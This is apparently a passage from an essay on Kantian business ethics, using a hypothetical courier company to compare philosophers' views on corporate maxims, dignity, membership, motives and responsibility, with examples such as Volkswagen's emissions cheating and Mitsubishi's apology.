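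A group maxim also depends on conditions that the courier company probably doesn't meet. Members must at least have freely consented to belong to the group and to its way of making decisions, and the group's discussions must be transparent so that members know what they are choosing. Couriers and junior engineers never agreed to how the managers make decisions, and nobody tells them what the managers discuss. If these are the right conditions, the management team may have a maxim while the company as a whole has none. The company would come closer to having one if it gave its workers the say that Bowie recommends.

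### Duties without dignity

If a firm is a Kantian agent, it seems to have dignity as well as duties, because Kant bases both on rational nature rather than on anything specific to humans. The courier company would then have basic moral rights, such as those to life and liberty, and a regulator who closed it down might be doing something like killing a person. Philosophers call this the corporate autonomy problem.

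Kant does not base a person's dignity on the capacity to suffer, so he would not accept the usual solution, which is that firms lack the rights people have because they cannot feel pain. Mansell and colleagues describe the philosopher Jon Garthoff's version, in which a company has obligations because it can weigh reasons through its procedures, but has no rights of its own because it cannot suffer. Garthoff contrasts this with an infant, which has rights but no obligations because it can suffer but cannot weigh reasons.

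A 2022 reply to the problem in the Journal of Business Ethics stays closer to Kant. It argues that a firm is a derivative agent, which people create to pursue particular ends and which depends on them to act. A derivative agent can have duties, but it is not an end in itself and has no basic moral rights. The reply also distinguishes respect from esteem. People owe unconditional respect to every person but not to a firm, though they can esteem a firm that governs itself morally, as something its members have achieved together.

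This view fits common opinion well. Owners may wind up the courier company, and a buyer may split it in two, without violating anyone's dignity, provided they treat the staff and couriers properly. The company's managers could not complain that a regulator was using the company merely as a means. The view fits less easily with Hess's requirement that a firm treat its own "humanity" as an end, since on this view a firm has no humanity of the kind Kant's formula protects.

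If a company's agency comes from its members, a sceptic will ask why its duties don't come from them too. If they do, the duties really belong to the members, and Altman was right. A defender of corporate duties can point to duties that outlast the people who took them on. If a courier company promises a bonus in March and all of its managers leave in April, the couriers still have a claim in May, and not only against the people who left. In law, this is because the company is a party to the contract. The two sides disagree about whether the company also has a moral duty of its own, or whether the new managers merely have a duty to honour the contract.

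### Who belongs to the company

Strudler grants that some groups can have beliefs and intentions, but doubts that a large corporation is one of them. In 2000 he and William Laufer argued that the actions of a corporation's agents can count as the corporation's own. Strudler has since given up that view, and says he has failed to persuade Laufer to do the same.

His main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers, directed by managers, fitted diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests. He asks who makes up the group that did this. If it is only the managers and the engineers they recruited, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. Blaming the corporation adds something only if it includes other people, such as those who install windscreens or serve lunch. But they knew nothing about the devices and had no say in the matter.

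Strudler compares a corporation's employees to the crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the enslaved crew scrub the deck. Only the three pirates turned the ship. He accepts that a corporation is not a slave ship, but in both cases most people take orders without being consulted on the direction.

French's decision structure does not solve this problem, because a chart cannot by itself make anyone part of an agent. Strudler imagines drawing up a chart that names himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, and authorises Strudler to commit a crime. If he then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the three have not done it together. Employment does not solve the problem either. If Volkswagen sacks a man who trims its trees and hires him back as a contractor to do the same job, it seems arbitrary to say that the trimming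 used to be Volkswagen's act and no longer is.

Pettit adds that members commit themselves to stand by what the firm's leaders say on its behalf. Strudler replies that most employees agree to do a certain job for a certain wage and have no reason to promise anything more. For example, someone may work for a weapons manufacturer because she needs the money, and protest against the company at weekends.

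His argument is even stronger for platform companies, where it is hard to say whether the workers belong to the firm. If the courier company includes everyone who works for it, the couriers are part of the agent that cheated them and share the blame for it. If it excludes them because their contracts call them self-employed, then who belongs to a moral agent depends on how a lawyer worded the contracts.

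However, a group agent can act without the agreement of all its members. A state can break a treaty that most of its citizens have never heard of, and Kant thought a state could do wrong in this way. French could say that a company also acts through the people who have authority to act for it, and that blaming the company does not mean blaming the canteen staff. Strudler would answer that the company is then only its leaders under another name. That answer is convincing for a single decision, but less so over time, because the leaders change while the company's promises, habits and faulty model remain.

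### Doing right because it pays

Another objection to Kantian business ethics concerns motives. Kant gives moral worth only to acts done from duty, and firms may treat people well because it is profitable. Suppose the courier company discovers the limit, then removes it and pays the missing bonuses because a newspaper is about to publish the story. The company seems to deserve little credit, and a critic might say that a profit-seeking firm could never deserve more.

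This affects the worth of what the company does, but not whether it may do it. Like Kant's merchant, the courier company does what it ought to do when it pays the bonuses, whatever its reasons. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom makes the same distinction about the software company Salesforce, which promised during the Black Lives Matter protests to double the number of Black employees in leadership positions and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses. People who suspected that it was protecting its profits could still agree that it was doing the right thing, though they had a reason to admire or trust it less.

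The maxim that a team tests should still include the purpose of a scheme, such as saving money by keeping couriers uninformed. But the team can approve a policy without knowing why the company keeps to what is permissible.

Kleingeld's account complicates this a little. A company that asks for consent only because lawsuits are expensive does not ask on principle, so it fails her condition. It would still be right to ask its couriers and to stop when they refuse, but it would be acting on a wrong maxim, like the man who resuscitates strangers to become famous.

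A firm may also be able to deserve credit. MacArthur expects a group's incentives to be mixed in almost every decision, and notes that Kant thought the same of individuals. Rozeboom argues that neither wanting to make a profit nor lacking feelings rules out credit, which depends on direct concern for the people involved. This concern shows in how an agent makes decisions. For example, an agent that respects someone treats her choices as final on matters that are hers to decide, keeps track of how its plans affect those matters, and lets her speak before it acts.

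A company can build these habits into its procedures. The courier company could treat a courier's refusal as final, whatever the savings, and could require managers to hear from couriers before changing their pay. Rozeboom does not claim that many companies do this. Such procedures also have to fit the people they concern. The office company WeWork imposed a strict vegetarian policy on its employees partly for their health, which showed concern for them but not much respect.

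A firm's motives may in one way be easier to judge than a person's. Kant doubted that people could be certain of their own motives, but companies write many of their reasons down. If a company's minutes record that couriers will have a right to refuse "until recruitment improves", the company is clearly not granting that right on principle.

### Who answers, signs and takes the blame

A team that runs a Kantian test has to decide who answers its questions and who signs the result, and the two philosophical camps give different advice. For the limit that nobody intended, the views imply roughly the following:

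| View | Whose maxim the test judges | Who answers and signs | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Each person's, if Kant's ethics is to apply at all | Each person, for their own decisions | Individuals, or the company under some other moral theory |
| Scharding | One for each person, rebuilt from their part | The manager, engineer and lawyer, each for their own part | Each of them, for whatever they failed to check |
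| French | The company's, as its policies and procedures express it | Whoever the company's structure authorises, on its behalf | The company, and perhaps individuals too |
| Hess | The company's own | Authorised staff, drawing on people who understand couriers' lives | The company, if it could have acted on better principles |
| MacArthur | The one that the group adopted in discussion | The managers together | The group, for setting a target without asking who would pay for it |
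| Strudler | That of the managers and the people they enlisted | Those people, by name | Those people, though the company's funds may pay |

The 2022 reply agrees with the defenders of corporate duties on this point and adds only that the company has no dignity to protect when people blame it.

Every view requires asking the people who made the decisions what they were trying to do, because nobody else can say. Couriers can say whether they would accept the terms, but they cannot state the managers' maxim. If a company leaves the whole test to an ethics officer who was not at the meetings, the officer will have to guess the maxim.

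If only individuals can do wrong, it is not enough for each person to sign for their own part. The manager can honestly sign for the target, the engineer for the model and the lawyer for the announcement, while nobody signs for the combined result. The company can prevent this by making one person responsible for checking it before release, and giving her enough time and access to do so. If she does not check what happens to couriers near the target, she is responsible for that failure. A firm can therefore close many responsibility gaps in advance, even if it is not a moral agent.

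If the company itself can do wrong, an officer's signature commits the company, including managers who join later. Individuals may then avoid blame by pointing to the company, as Garrett's description of innocent managers suggests. Individualist views carry the opposite risk, that the company will blame the engineer because she worked on the model last, even though the manager set the target and the deadline.

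Ignorance is a risk whether or not firms can have duties. Mansell and colleagues describe Garrath Williams's argument against assuming that agents are less responsible when they are less able to see what they ought to do. If that were so, a company with second-rate executives would be less to blame for its misconduct than a well-run one, and the courier company could reduce its guilt by keeping its engineers and lawyers apart. Williams looks instead at how people share out responsibilities, and thinks that well-designed regulation helps companies meet theirs.

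Answering for a wrong also involves facing the people who suffered it. French thought that being responsible means being liable to answer to someone. LeBar tests this on Mitsubishi's 2015 apology to James Murphy, an American prisoner of war who had been forced to work in its copper mine in 1944 and 1945. Seven executives met him in private and bowed, and one spoke of his responsibility "as a fellow human being." Murphy was moved by how much feeling they put into the apology.

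The executives had presumably played no part in running the mine seventy years earlier, so the apology makes most sense as the company's, but the feeling that made it sincere was the executives'. LeBar thinks this is a problem for anyone who holds both that corporations are full members of the moral community and that such members must be capable of guilt and resentment. So even if the courier company is an agent in its own right, an automatic message of regret is not enough. Someone has to explain to the couriers what happened and listen to them.

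Whether a firm owes money is easier to settle than whether it is guilty. Strudler wants prosecutors to stop charging corporations with crimes, because a conviction condemns many people who did nothing wrong. But he thinks the corporation's funds may be used to pay for what its managers do in their jobs, since shareholders accept that risk when they invest. So even if the operations manager has left by the time anyone discovers the limit, the firm can still pay the couriers their bonuses.
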